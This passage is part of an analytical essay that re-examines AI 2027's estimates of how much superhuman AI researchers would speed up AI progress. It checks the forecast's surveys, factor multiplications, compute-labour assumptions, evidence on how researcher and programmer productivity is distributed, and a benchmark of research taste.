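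Researchers 2 and 4 answered some of the questions only in words, such as "massively speeds things up", so their products depend on how those words are converted into numbers. Researcher 3's contribution to the average can still be estimated. The geometric midpoints of that person's ranges multiply to about 2,800x. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used those midpoints and the average for all five people is 14x, then the other four average about 3.7x. The direct answers from those four average 3.5x.

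The factors and the direct answers also measure different things. Most of the factor estimates cover only the experimental parts of a project, which could go twice as fast without the whole project doing so. But the list leaves out other sources of speedup, such as faster coding and theoretical analysis, which may be why researcher 5's direct answer was higher. The gap between 14x and 5x is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the view that multiplying factors exaggerates speedups, and a weaker reason to cut the superhuman coder's 5.85x to about 2x.

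### Few respondents, mostly acquaintances

Even a random sample of five would be weak evidence of what frontier researchers believe. The range from the lowest answer to the highest would contain the median view of all frontier researchers about 94% of the time. It would miss only if all five answers fell on the same side of that median, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In the interviews, that range was 1.5x to 20x, so the median frontier researcher could easily have said 2x or 15x.

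Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and warns that they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade. The same bias probably affects a survey that two forecasters of rapid progress conducted among their friends. The friends may also have discussed these questions with one another for years, so their eight answers may reflect fewer than eight independent opinions.

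The interviews are also not fully independent of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the interview scenario "coincidentally quite similar" to their own, but Jurkovic, one of the three authors, also wrote AI 2027's timelines supplement with Lifland, and Forethought thanks Lifland and Romeo Dean, another AI 2027 author, for feedback. These ties make the similarity less of a coincidence, and they make any agreement between the interviews and the other surveys less impressive than if strangers had designed them, though they are not evidence that anyone steered the answers.

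A survey with more respondents would be less noisy, but it could still be biased by who chooses to answer. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools helped them (METR, 2026). Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, but the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate such gains.

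### Estimating speedups that nobody has experienced

METR's survey also shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers, even when people are describing their current work. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3x as fast with AI, but three questions about the *value* of the work gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. Speed and value can differ because people with fast tools may take on tasks that were previously not worth their time. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, without the project gaining much from it. METR also worded two of the value questions so that their answers should roughly match, but the answers differed noticeably.

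Large estimates seem especially unreliable. Seven people in METR's survey gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. METR could look at public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In an earlier METR trial, developers misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

All these people were judging tools they used at work, whereas the respondents behind AI 2027's multipliers were judging companies that have never existed. Of the questions in the four surveys, those about compute are the easiest to connect to experience, since researchers sometimes gain or lose access to chips. Far fewer can have any sense, especially during a single interview, of what a company with 900 times its normal labour would achieve.

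METR recommends that AI companies define more carefully what such surveys measure, and ask managers or people who study productivity rather than individual staff. Both suggestions would have helped here. The survey of friends needed a definition of "the best" and a statement of what happens to compute. A research manager who has moved chips and people between teams has seen more of what limits a whole company than someone working on one project.

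### A pilot with stricter definitions

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, ran a pilot survey on a closely related question, the probability that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The respondents were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on public forecasting platforms.

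METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in physical compute with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by the same factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This corresponds roughly to an AI 2027 multiplier of 5, which triples the overall rate of progress.

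The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. These probabilities are unconditional, so they include the chance that AIs won't be capable enough by then. METR also asked how likely the acceleration would be if AIs did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. With that condition, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

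Neither pair of numbers is a direct test of the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI can beat people at month-long projects without being able to do a top researcher's whole job, let alone 30 times as fast. A condition closer to a superhuman AI researcher was that a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

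The deadline lowers all these probabilities. The two-year period had to end before 2029, so it had to begin by the start of 2027. If AIs could replace researchers only from early 2028, the remaining months would have to make up for a year at roughly the normal pace. A forecaster could therefore expect a very large speedup from such AIs and still give a low probability. The AI 2027 scenario would easily meet the condition, since OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 25x in August 2027.

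The pilot's definitions are much more precise than those of the four surveys, but METR still found signs that some participants had interpreted them differently. It regards the results as only suggestive because the sample was small, the experts were not representative of the AI field, and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

Forecasters like these have also tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports experts' predictions, made in late 2025, of how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. This is a reason to be wary of the pilot's low probabilities, though underestimating how soon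 an AI can solve hard problems is a different mistake from underestimating how much it would speed up research.

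## 25x for a superhuman AI researcher: three calculations, two of them kept

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole research job, so the company no longer waits on human work, but it still has a limited number of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to own the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in 2027. That is about 6,000 chips for each of its roughly 1,700 human researchers. With 5% of those chips it could run the equivalent of 50,000 SARs, each 30 times as fast as the best human. The remaining chips would come to about 190 per SAR. Because each SAR does 30 hours of work in an hour, it would have only about six chip-hours per hour of work, compared with 6,000 for a human researcher.

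The multiplier therefore depends on how much more progress the SARs can get out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this in three ways.

| Estimate | Calculation | Multiplier (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor list | Multiply the superhuman coder's 5x by seven further factors | 417x (130 to 1,900) |
| Stepwise estimate | Speed up the human staff, then adjust for numbers, skill and diversity | 26x (8 to 139) |
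| Interview estimate | Adjust the interviewees' answer of about 5x | 24x (5 to 112) |

They thought 417x was too high and settled on 25x, because the other two estimates seemed more reliable and had "surprisingly converged".

### Twelve factors and 417x

The factor list extends the method used to get 5x for the superhuman coder (SC). Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways SARs could speed up research beyond what SCs would achieve, and guessed a range for each.

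| Further factor | Guessed range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4.00 |
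| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |
| Product | | 74 |

Multiplying 74 by 5 gives 370, somewhat less than the published figure. Using the SC's unrounded 5.8x gives about 430, so the spreadsheet probably used the unrounded multiplier.

Four of the seven factors extend gains that the SC's multiplier already includes. Flexible prioritization, for example, appears in both lists with a midpoint of 2.12, for a combined gain of 4.5x. The other three are less waste, smaller experiments and fancier experiments. At the midpoints, the combined gains from all four imply about 80 times as much progress per hour of chip time, before any improvement in taste or any penalty for lack of diversity.

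The 4.5x for prioritization is hard to reconcile with the example of a top team that goes from 20% of the chips to all of them and becomes about five times as fast. The other teams then stop, so the company speeds up 4.5x only if the top team was already producing 90% of its progress. SARs might do better by moving chips between much smaller projects. But one of Forethought's interviewees expected little gain from better allocation, because companies already work hard to use their chips well, particularly in large experiments.

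Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say which factors they distrust, only that the result "feels too high". This judgement has a large effect on the forecast. The geometric mean of all three estimates is 64x, and giving the factor list a weight of only one fifth would still have produced a multiplier of about 44x. At least one of the methods must also be flawed, since the factor list's interval starts at 130 and the interview estimate's ends at 112.

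### The same staff, 30 times as fast

The stepwise estimate starts with a simpler company, in which a digital copy replaces each employee and finishes tasks 30 times as fast. If the chips also ran 30 times as fast, the company would progress exactly 30 times as fast. With ordinary chips, each hour of a copy's work gets only a thirtieth of the usual compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that a frontier company with a tenth of its compute would progress at 0.4 times its normal speed. To get from a tenth to a thirtieth, they assume that every tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor. A thirtyfold cut is log 30 / log 10, or about 1.48, tenfold cuts, so the speed falls to

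0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

The forecast gives this value as 0.22, but it is 0.26. This step therefore gives a speedup of 30 × 0.26, or about 7.8x, instead of 7x. The correction raises the final stepwise estimate from 26x to 29x.

The choice of 0.4 matters much more than the slip. Other values with some support would give very different results.

| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Origin of the value | Speedup from a staff 30 times as fast | Final stepwise estimate |
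|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lowest answer in the Slack poll | 2.8x | 10x |
| 0.35 | Greenblatt's exponent for compute | 6.5x | 24x |
| 0.4 | The forecast's own guess | 7.8x | 29x |
| 0.5 | Slack median without the answer for theory | 10.8x | 40x |
| 0.6 | Slack median | 14.1x | 52x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had reasons to use a value below the Slack median of 0.6, but this roughly halved the result. With 0.6, the stepwise estimate would have been about twice the interview estimate, and they could not have said that the two converged.

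The table also depends on the assumption that a second tenfold cut in compute hurts no more than the first. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a more general model in which research effort depends on compute and labour with a constant "elasticity of substitution", a measure of how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. The rule in AI 2027 corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also assume an elasticity of 1 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and flag the assumption as important.

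If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, research speed would be

1 / (*g*/*K* + (1 − *g*)/*L*)

where *K* is compute and *L* is labour, both relative to today, and *g* is a constant. For a tenth of the compute to give 0.4 times the speed, *g* must be 1/6. A staff 30 times as fast then speeds up research 5.1x instead of 7.8x, and no amount of extra labour could take the speedup past 6x unless it also made better use of each experiment. Both formulas fit the guess of 0.4 exactly, so asking researchers about a tenth of their compute can't tell us which is right.

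A ceiling of 6x would mean that today's researchers are already fairly close to the point where more labour stops helping. Greenblatt doubts that the present mix of labour and compute happens to lie near such a point, which is a reason to expect an elasticity above 0.5, though not to expect exactly 1.

After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AIs don't need to sleep. An AI that works 30 times as fast as a person and never stops is arguably 60 or 100 times as fast overall. Lifland would have raised the 7x to about 10x, which would take the final estimate to 37x. The forecast keeps 7x, which Kokotajlo preferred because extra working hours are worth less than faster thinking and because he didn't want to extrapolate from a tenfold cut in compute to a hundredfold one.

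### Adding numbers and skill

The next step gives the company 30 times as many of these fast workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this speeds up progress by a further 3x, with an interval of 1.5 to 6. The extra workers could watch experiments and stop them early, as SCs would. They could also put 30 times as much thought into each design, or pursue research that needs little compute, such as machine learning theory. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Lifland similarly writes that companies with vast amounts of labour can shift towards research that depends less on experiments.

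If adding workers helped as much as speeding them up, this step would be worth another 7.8x. The 3x therefore already includes a large discount for the difficulty of dividing up research. One of Forethought's interviewees worried that the discount could be even larger, since engineers on a big project have to review each other's code, and adding more of them can slow the project down. Another thought that AIs might coordinate much better than people, partly because many would be copies of the same model.

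The third step makes every worker as good as the company's best. In the survey of friends, the median answer was that a company of its best people would go 6.25 times as fast as a company of its median people. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume its speed is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gain is √6.25, or 2.5x, with an interval of 1.25 to 5.

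The 6.25x covers engineering skill as well as research taste, and a company with 900 times its normal labour probably has little use for better engineers. For AIs above the SAR level, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey's 3.25x for taste alone, because engineering may no longer hold research back. The same reasoning seems to apply just as well to the SAR. Replacing 2.5 with √3.25, or 1.8, lowers the stepwise estimate to 19x and the interview estimate to 17x.

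The last step is a penalty for lack of diversity, since SARs would mostly be copies of one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the penalty multiplies progress by between 0.25 and 0.95. (Elsewhere they give the lower bound as 0.28, which makes little difference.) The geometric midpoint is 0.49, and 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 is about 26.

The published interval of 8 to 139 is harder to reproduce. If the 7x is exact and the other three ranges are independent lognormals, the interval is 8 to 84. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no range for the 7x, though the Slack answers alone would allow anything from 2.8x to 30x.

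### Starting from the interviews

The interview estimate needs fewer steps, because Forethought's interviewees had already considered 30 copies of every employee, each 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the speedup in software progress alone, because about half of all AI progress comes from more compute. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for skill, which gives 25x, or 24x in their simulation.

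Doubling the overall speedup to get the software speedup is a shortcut. If compute grows at its usual pace and software improves 9 times as fast, the overall speedup is (9 + 1) / 2, or 5x. A 5x overall speedup therefore converts to 9x for software, not 10x, which lowers the final estimate from 25x to 22.5x. The shortcut is less accurate for small speedups. The most pessimistic interviewee's 1.5x converts to 2x for software, but doubling gives 3x. Converting each interviewee's answer for the shortest period before averaging gives 8.4x for software and a final estimate of 21x.

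The interviews also produced an estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland did not use. Before asking about the whole field, the interviewers had each researcher pick a major project they had worked on and estimate how much faster it would have gone with the copies. Four gave numbers: 1.5x, 2x to 10x, 8x to 11x, and 10x. The geometric mean, using the midpoint of each range, is also 5x.

A single project gets little benefit from the industry's future chip purchases, so there is no obvious reason to double this answer. If software progress sped up only as much as individual projects do, the multiplier before the adjustment for skill would be 5x instead of 9x or 10x. The copies could make up the difference by choosing better projects or doing them to a higher standard. But the interviewees would have to expect a gain of nearly 2x from those sources, and some doubted that better choices would help much.

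Davidson and Houlden later estimated the speedup from almost the same workforce, combining surveys of researchers with a list of possible gains and a simple economic model. They expect software to improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Their median is close to the 9x from the interviews and well below the 21x that the stepwise estimate gives for the same workforce before adjusting for skill and diversity. Davidson also co-wrote the interview study, so the 8x is not fully independent support for the interviews.

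### How 26x and 24x came to agree

The stepwise and interview estimates both use the 2.5x factor for skill, which comes from the same eight friends. If its true value were 1.25x, the bottom of its interval, both estimates would halve and agree just as well, so their agreement is not evidence that the factor is right.

Most of the independent evidence is about the company with 30 fast copies of every employee. The stepwise estimate for that company is 7 × 3, or 21x, and the interview estimate is 10x, or 9x with the exact conversion. The two methods differ by about a factor of two on the only scenario they both cover.

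The two estimates are close because Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the diversity penalty only to the stepwise one. The interviewees were asked about copies of every employee, which would preserve the company's mix of people. Replacing those copies with near-identical SARs would lose that mix, so the penalty should apply to the interview estimate too. With the penalty, the interview estimate falls from 24x to about 12x, or to 11x with the exact conversion. The stepwise estimate is 29x with its exponent corrected.

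The two published estimates are within 8% of each other. Even if they were fully independent, with errors as large as their intervals imply, they would agree this closely only about one time in twenty. The close match is mostly luck, and it is little evidence that 25x is accurate.

The corrected estimates of 11x and 29x still support a multiplier in the tens, and their geometric mean is 18x. The forecast's 25x is between the two, closer to the higher one. Using 1.8 for skill would lower both estimates further, while using the Slack poll's 0.6 for the effect of less compute would raise the stepwise estimate considerably.

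### The implications for the coder's 5x

The best argument for discarding 417x is that multiplying many guesses compounds their errors. A researcher who gives one answer for the whole company can allow for overlaps between the sources of speedup, and any mistake enters the calculation once. The factor list contains twelve guesses, counting the five behind the SC's multiplier. If each were 26% too high, a bias nobody could detect in a guess of "1.5 to 3", the product would be 17 times too high, which is the difference between 417x and 25x.

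This argument supports the interview estimate most, because that estimate begins with a direct answer and changes it twice. It only partly supports the stepwise estimate, which multiplies four numbers, because Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed two of them without survey data.

The argument also counts against the SC's 5x, which comes from five of the twelve guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede this but don't estimate how much lower the SC's multiplier should be. If all twelve factors are too high by the same percentage, the SC's 5.85x falls to 1.8x. If the larger factors are too high by more, in proportion to their logarithms, it falls to 2.6x. Both are within the 1.5x to 3.5x range that Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas gave for an SC with Greenblatt's central exponent.

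The SC's 5x could still be right if all the error were in the seven factors for the SAR, whose combined effect would then have to shrink from 74x to 5x. Some of those factors look especially doubtful, and the two for research taste have no counterpart in the SC's list. But four of the seven extend gains already included in the SC's 5x, and it would be odd for the extensions to be badly wrong if the original guesses were about right.

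Lowering the SC's 5x would leave the SAR's 25x unchanged, because neither of the estimates behind the 25x uses the 5x. But it would make the step between the two milestones larger. In the forecast, going from an SC to an SAR makes research five times as fast. If the SC's multiplier were between 1.8x and 2.6x, the same step would make research 10 to 14 times as fast, and the company would have to start that step with much less help from its AIs.

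## 250x and 2,000x: extending the gap between median and top researchers

Nobody has worked with a researcher who is better than the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't ask anyone how much a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would speed up a company. Instead, they took a gap between human researchers and extended it upwards, using the 3.25x for research taste from their survey of friends. An SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, so they multiply the 25x of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by 3.25 twice:

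25 × 3.25² = 264

Rounding 3.25² down to 10 gives 250x.

Choosing 3.25x over the survey's 6.25x for all skills together matters a lot, because squaring the gap also squares any error in it. A gap of 2x would give a multiplier of 100x, 3.7x (which the authors adopted in December 2025) would give about 340x, and 6.25x would give about 980x. With eight answers from friends, the survey can't rule out much of that range.

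If the SAR's multiplier were also based on taste alone, it would fall to between 17x and 19x, and the SIAR's would be 180x to 200x.

### Better thinking and faster research

An SIAR is defined by the value of its thinking, but the friends estimated the speed of a whole company's research, which also depends on compute.

This mismatch may be harmless. If research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 when compute is fixed, as Greenblatt estimates, a company needs labour worth 8.5 times as much as another's to be 3.25 times as fast. An SIAR's labour is then worth 8.5², or about 73, times as much as an SAR's, which makes research 73^0.55, or 10.6, times as fast. This equals 3.25² because a constant exponent cancels out.

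It doesn't cancel out if the friends were really judging how much better the best people think, without allowing for scarce chips. Then two gaps of 3.25x in the value of labour would speed up research only 3.7x, and the SIAR's multiplier would be about 91x.

The exponent could also fall as good thinking becomes plentiful. An SAR workforce can already put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, and the 25x includes the benefit of that. The friends were comparing companies with ordinary numbers of people, where one person with excellent taste can save many others from wasting months. Better taste may add less in a company where thousands of fast AIs have already debated every experiment. But the extra debate can't replace better taste if that taste leads to experiments that humans and SARs would never have thought of.

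### From one company to every profession

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance from an SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in jumps. One jump is the distance from an SAR to an SIAR, and it multiplies research speed by about 10.

Part of the remaining distance comes from comparing against the whole profession instead of one company, because the median AI researcher in the world is less skilled than the median researcher at an elite company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the field's median researcher is slightly better than the company's worst, and they suppose that the worst is about as far below the company's median as the best is above it. This puts the field's median slightly less than one company gap below the company's median, so they estimate that doubling the wider gap adds a bit less than one jump (two company gaps).

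An ASI must also be superhuman at everything else. The forecast allows about half a jump for this, on the theory that much of an AI's extreme skill at AI research would be useful in other domains. This brings the total to 1.25 jumps, and 10^1.25 is about 18. Multiplying 250 by 18 gives roughly 4,400x, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce the 18 to 8 and get 2,000x.

They make this reduction because they expect returns to research effort to fall. They measure these returns with *r*, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* falls, the last jumps take longer to make. It is less clear why a lower *r* should make an ASI less useful once it exists, since an ASI's skill level is fixed by definition. They account for the change in *r* separately when they estimate the time to ASI, by raising the distance from 1.25 jumps to 1.5. Using 1.5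 jumps for the multiplier as well would give about 7,900x.

It is also questionable whether the half jump for other domains would increase research speed. An AI could gain the general ability needed to master law and medicine without getting better at choosing AI experiments. If only the other three quarters of a jump counted, the multiplier would be about 1,400x.

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the number of jumps. In their simulation of the time to ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland give this number an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. At a factor of 10 per jump, that range gives multipliers from 500x to almost 8 billion. The result is also very sensitive to the surveyed gap, because an ASI is 4.5 gaps above an SAR. Before any reduction, a gap of 2x gives an ASI multiplier of about 570x, and a gap of 6.25x gives about 95,000x.

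### Why the authors expect so much headroom

The extrapolation assumes that talent inside OpenBrain is lognormally distributed, that the best humans are far below any ceiling, and that each further multiplication of taste speeds up research as much as the last.

The lognormal assumption has little effect on the multipliers. It helps Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each milestone takes to reach, but the factor of 3.25² follows from the definition of an SIAR, whatever the distribution. A ceiling on taste would mean that no AI could become an SIAR, but it wouldn't determine how much an SIAR would speed up research if one existed. The 250x depends on the last assumption, that further gains in taste keep speeding up research at the same rate.

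Kokotajlo and Lifland think AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments. They see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range, and no reason to think humans are close to the limits of general intelligence. They need much less than 1,000x for their multipliers, since an ASI is only 80 times as useful as an SAR.

They base their estimate of how much researchers differ on their survey, conversations with researchers at AI companies, and salaries. Salaries are poor evidence because they can overstate or understate the gap. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million, and competitors may bid accordingly, even if the researcher is only slightly better than others. In the 1950s research laboratories that the physicist William Shockley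 studied, the best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100% more than average while producing ten times as much, according to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*.

The forecast also includes an argument from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would have about ten times the research taste of our best researchers, roughly matching an SIAR's taste. They call the argument highly speculative and hand-wavy.

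How far it gets depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that a company has 1,700 researchers, like OpenBrain, and that its best is 3.25 times as good as its median. If it had a million times as many researchers of the same standard, its best would improve by the following amounts:

| Distribution of skill | How people thin out towards the top | Improvement in the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
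| Power law | Each doubling of skill cuts the number of people by the same factor | 11x |
| Lognormal | Each doubling of skill cuts the number by a larger factor than the last | 2.8x |
| Exponential tail | Each equal step up in skill cuts the number by the same factor | 2.4x |

The guess of 10x is therefore consistent with a power law if there are a million Earths. With a thousand Earths, even a power law gives only 3.3x. The lognormal distribution that Kokotajlo and Lifland use elsewhere in the forecast gives much less than 10x for either number of Earths, although skill probably varies more across humanity than within one company.

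Lindy's law has the same limitation. An object's expected remaining life is proportional to its age only if lifetimes follow a power law. If lifetimes are exponential, like those of radioactive atoms, age doesn't affect expected remaining life. So applying the law to talent assumes the kind of tail that the argument needs.

A separate argument, which doesn't depend on the human tail, is that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. SIARs could change features that evolution could not easily change, such as brain size, the core learning algorithm or the architecture. Kokotajlo and Lifland think designs much more efficient than the human brain probably exist. They compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea until the water is too deep, then wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

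Elsewhere they point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never match the best chess programs. Chess does show that the top humans in a field can be far below the best possible performance. But a chess program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, whereas someone choosing AI experiments learns from expensive and noisy results. The argument makes it plausible that an AI could have much better taste than any human, but it gives no reason to choose 10x over 3x or 100x.

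### A long tail in output can have a low ceiling

Researchers have studied differences in human productivity for decades, mostly by counting what people produce. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that publication rates were roughly lognormal.

He suggested that producing a paper requires many abilities whose effects multiply. One version of his model has eight hurdles, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and persisting after a journal asks for changes. A person 50% better than average at each would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), so modest differences in skill can produce large differences in output. Several of the hurdles, such as writing adequately and responding to criticism,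 have little to do with choosing experiments.

Multiplying factors doesn't guarantee that the tail goes on indefinitely. Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) reproduced Shockley's curves with a model in which productivity is the product of three factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and a fixed maximum. The model even matched the ways Shockley's data departed from a lognormal distribution.

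At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men published 258 papers in four years. Under Zener's model, nobody could publish more than eight times the average, or about 13 papers. The best of 161 people would typically be at about 70% of that maximum, so even an unlimited number of additional scientists would not include anyone 1.5 times as productive as that person. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that human taste "does not appear to be asymptoting against any inherent limits", but data can give that impression even when there is a hard limit. Zener's maximum applies to people, and an AI might exceed it on all three factors.

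A much larger study, *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), supported a power law. It analysed 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, it counted articles published between 2000 and 2009 in the top five journals of each of 54 fields. A power law fitted these counts better than a bell curve in every field.

A distribution can easily fit publication counts better than a bell curve does. The sample also included only people who had published at least one article in a top journal, which left out everyone who had tried and failed. Joel Beck, Alexander Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the extreme skew may have come from the measures used. According to Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is*, their key demonstration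 was that a sample drawn only from the upper tail of a bell curve is heavily skewed even though the full population is symmetrical.

Aguinis later helped revise the power-law finding. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions across 229 samples of individual output. An exponential tail fit best in 75% of the samples, and of the shapes in the table above, it makes finding a vastly better human least likely.

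Joo and colleagues also associate each shape with a cause. They link exponential tails to people who accumulate results at different steady rates, and power laws to rare, very large jumps in output. They take a lognormal distribution as a sign that past output increases future output. A scientist with an early success gets more funding, students and attention, and so has more successes. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. If this effect explains much of why scientific output is lognormal, the output distribution is weak evidence that talent is lognormal.

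This is why measures of output can't settle how much research taste varies. Output also depends on access to chips, and giving everyone at an AI company a star researcher's taste would not give them the star's share of the chips. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) mentions a common claim that the top 10% of scientists receive five times as many citations as the other 90%, and warns that people often overstate such differences.

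### Programmers differ less than the legend

Studies of programmers come closer to measuring skill, because everybody does the same task. The most famous result comes from a 1966 experiment in which Grant and Sackman timed twelve professionals debugging programs. The slowest took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, showed that this ratio mixed people who worked at an interactive terminal with people who waited two hours for each result. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions reduces it to 14 to 1. Leaving out the three people who wrote in assembly language, which is more laborious, reduces it to 9.5 to 1.

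Even the corrected ratio depends on the two most extreme people, and it tends to grow with the number of people in the study. Prechelt therefore collected data on 614 people doing 61 tasks and compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. The ratio was usually about 2 to 1. A field study of 166 professionals at 35 organisations had found a ratio of 1.9 to 1.

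This modest ratio is compatible with the friends' estimates. If speed is lognormal and the typical member of the upper half is twice as fast as the typical member of the lower half, the best of 1,700 people would be about 5.3 times as fast as the median, close to the 6.25x for all skills together. A 3.25x gap in taste requires a ratio of only 1.6 between the two halves, which is easy to believe.

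But Prechelt's data also had a long tail of very slow people, not very fast ones, so extrapolating upwards probably exaggerates the gap between median and top researchers. In a later set of Prechelt's data, the ratio between the 90th and 50th percentiles of working time is 3.7, which means that a slow programmer took 3.7 times as long as the median one. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports this ratio but wrongly concludes from it that good programmers are about four times as productive as average.

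Most of these people were also students working on short, well-specified tasks. The results are better evidence about engineering than about taste, and the SIAR calculation leaves out engineering.

### What selective hiring does to the gap

AI companies hire very selectively, so the spread of skill inside one company can look quite different from the spread across the field. Suppose the logarithm of research skill follows a bell curve across the field, and a company hires the top 1%, or 1,700 people. Its worst researcher is 2.3 standard deviations above the field's median, its median researcher is 2.6 above, and its best is 4.4 above. The best is therefore about seven times as far above the company's median as the worst is below it. Inside the company, talent would seem to have a long upper tail and almost no lower one, although the field is symmetrical on a log scale.

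Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed something similar in salaries, which suggested to them that the median researcher is closer to the worst than to the best. They think the hiring cutoff partly explains this, but they ignored it because they ran out of time.

The cutoff affects the 2,000x most, because AI 2027 places the field's median researcher slightly above the company's worst. In this example the field's median is much lower, about 1.4 company gaps below the company's median. Changing the comparison group then adds 1.4 jumps instead of about three quarters of one, which brings the ASI multiplier to more than 20,000x before any reduction. This would mean that AI 2027's definition of ASI describes a far more capable AI than estimated, not that ASI would be easier to build.

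AI 2027 also guesses elsewhere that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least three times the taste of the world's median AI researcher, and possibly ten times. A ratio of ten would add two full jumps, which alone would raise the 250x to 25,000x.

Real hiring is also less accurate than in the example. Companies choose people partly for past results, which depend on luck and resources. Some apparent stars will have been lucky, so the gap in skill between the median and the best could be smaller than the gap in their records.

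### Attempts to measure research taste

A direct test would have people choose among experiments and then run all of them to see who chose best. Running them all is expensive, so existing tests use substitutes for the results.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers in *TASTE*. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. Each proposal got scores from 1 to 5 from four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

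Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements a researcher was very confident in, but stayed around or below chance for the others.

Baig and colleagues limited their benchmark to the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the choices. Nearly all the other models had agreement rates statistically indistinguishable from chance.

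Fable 5 did better on pairs that answered different questions, scoring 69%, so it must have scored well below chance on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. This is apparently because models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. The comparison also favours the humans, who could talk to a colleague before settling on their scores.

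The low agreement among humans matters more for the 3.25x estimate. To make it, Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends needed some idea of which colleagues had the best taste. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which proposal is better, they may identify good taste mainly by past results, which are an unreliable guide. In the recorded discussions, the most common source of disagreement was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%). Different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty accounted for 21%, and in 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal.

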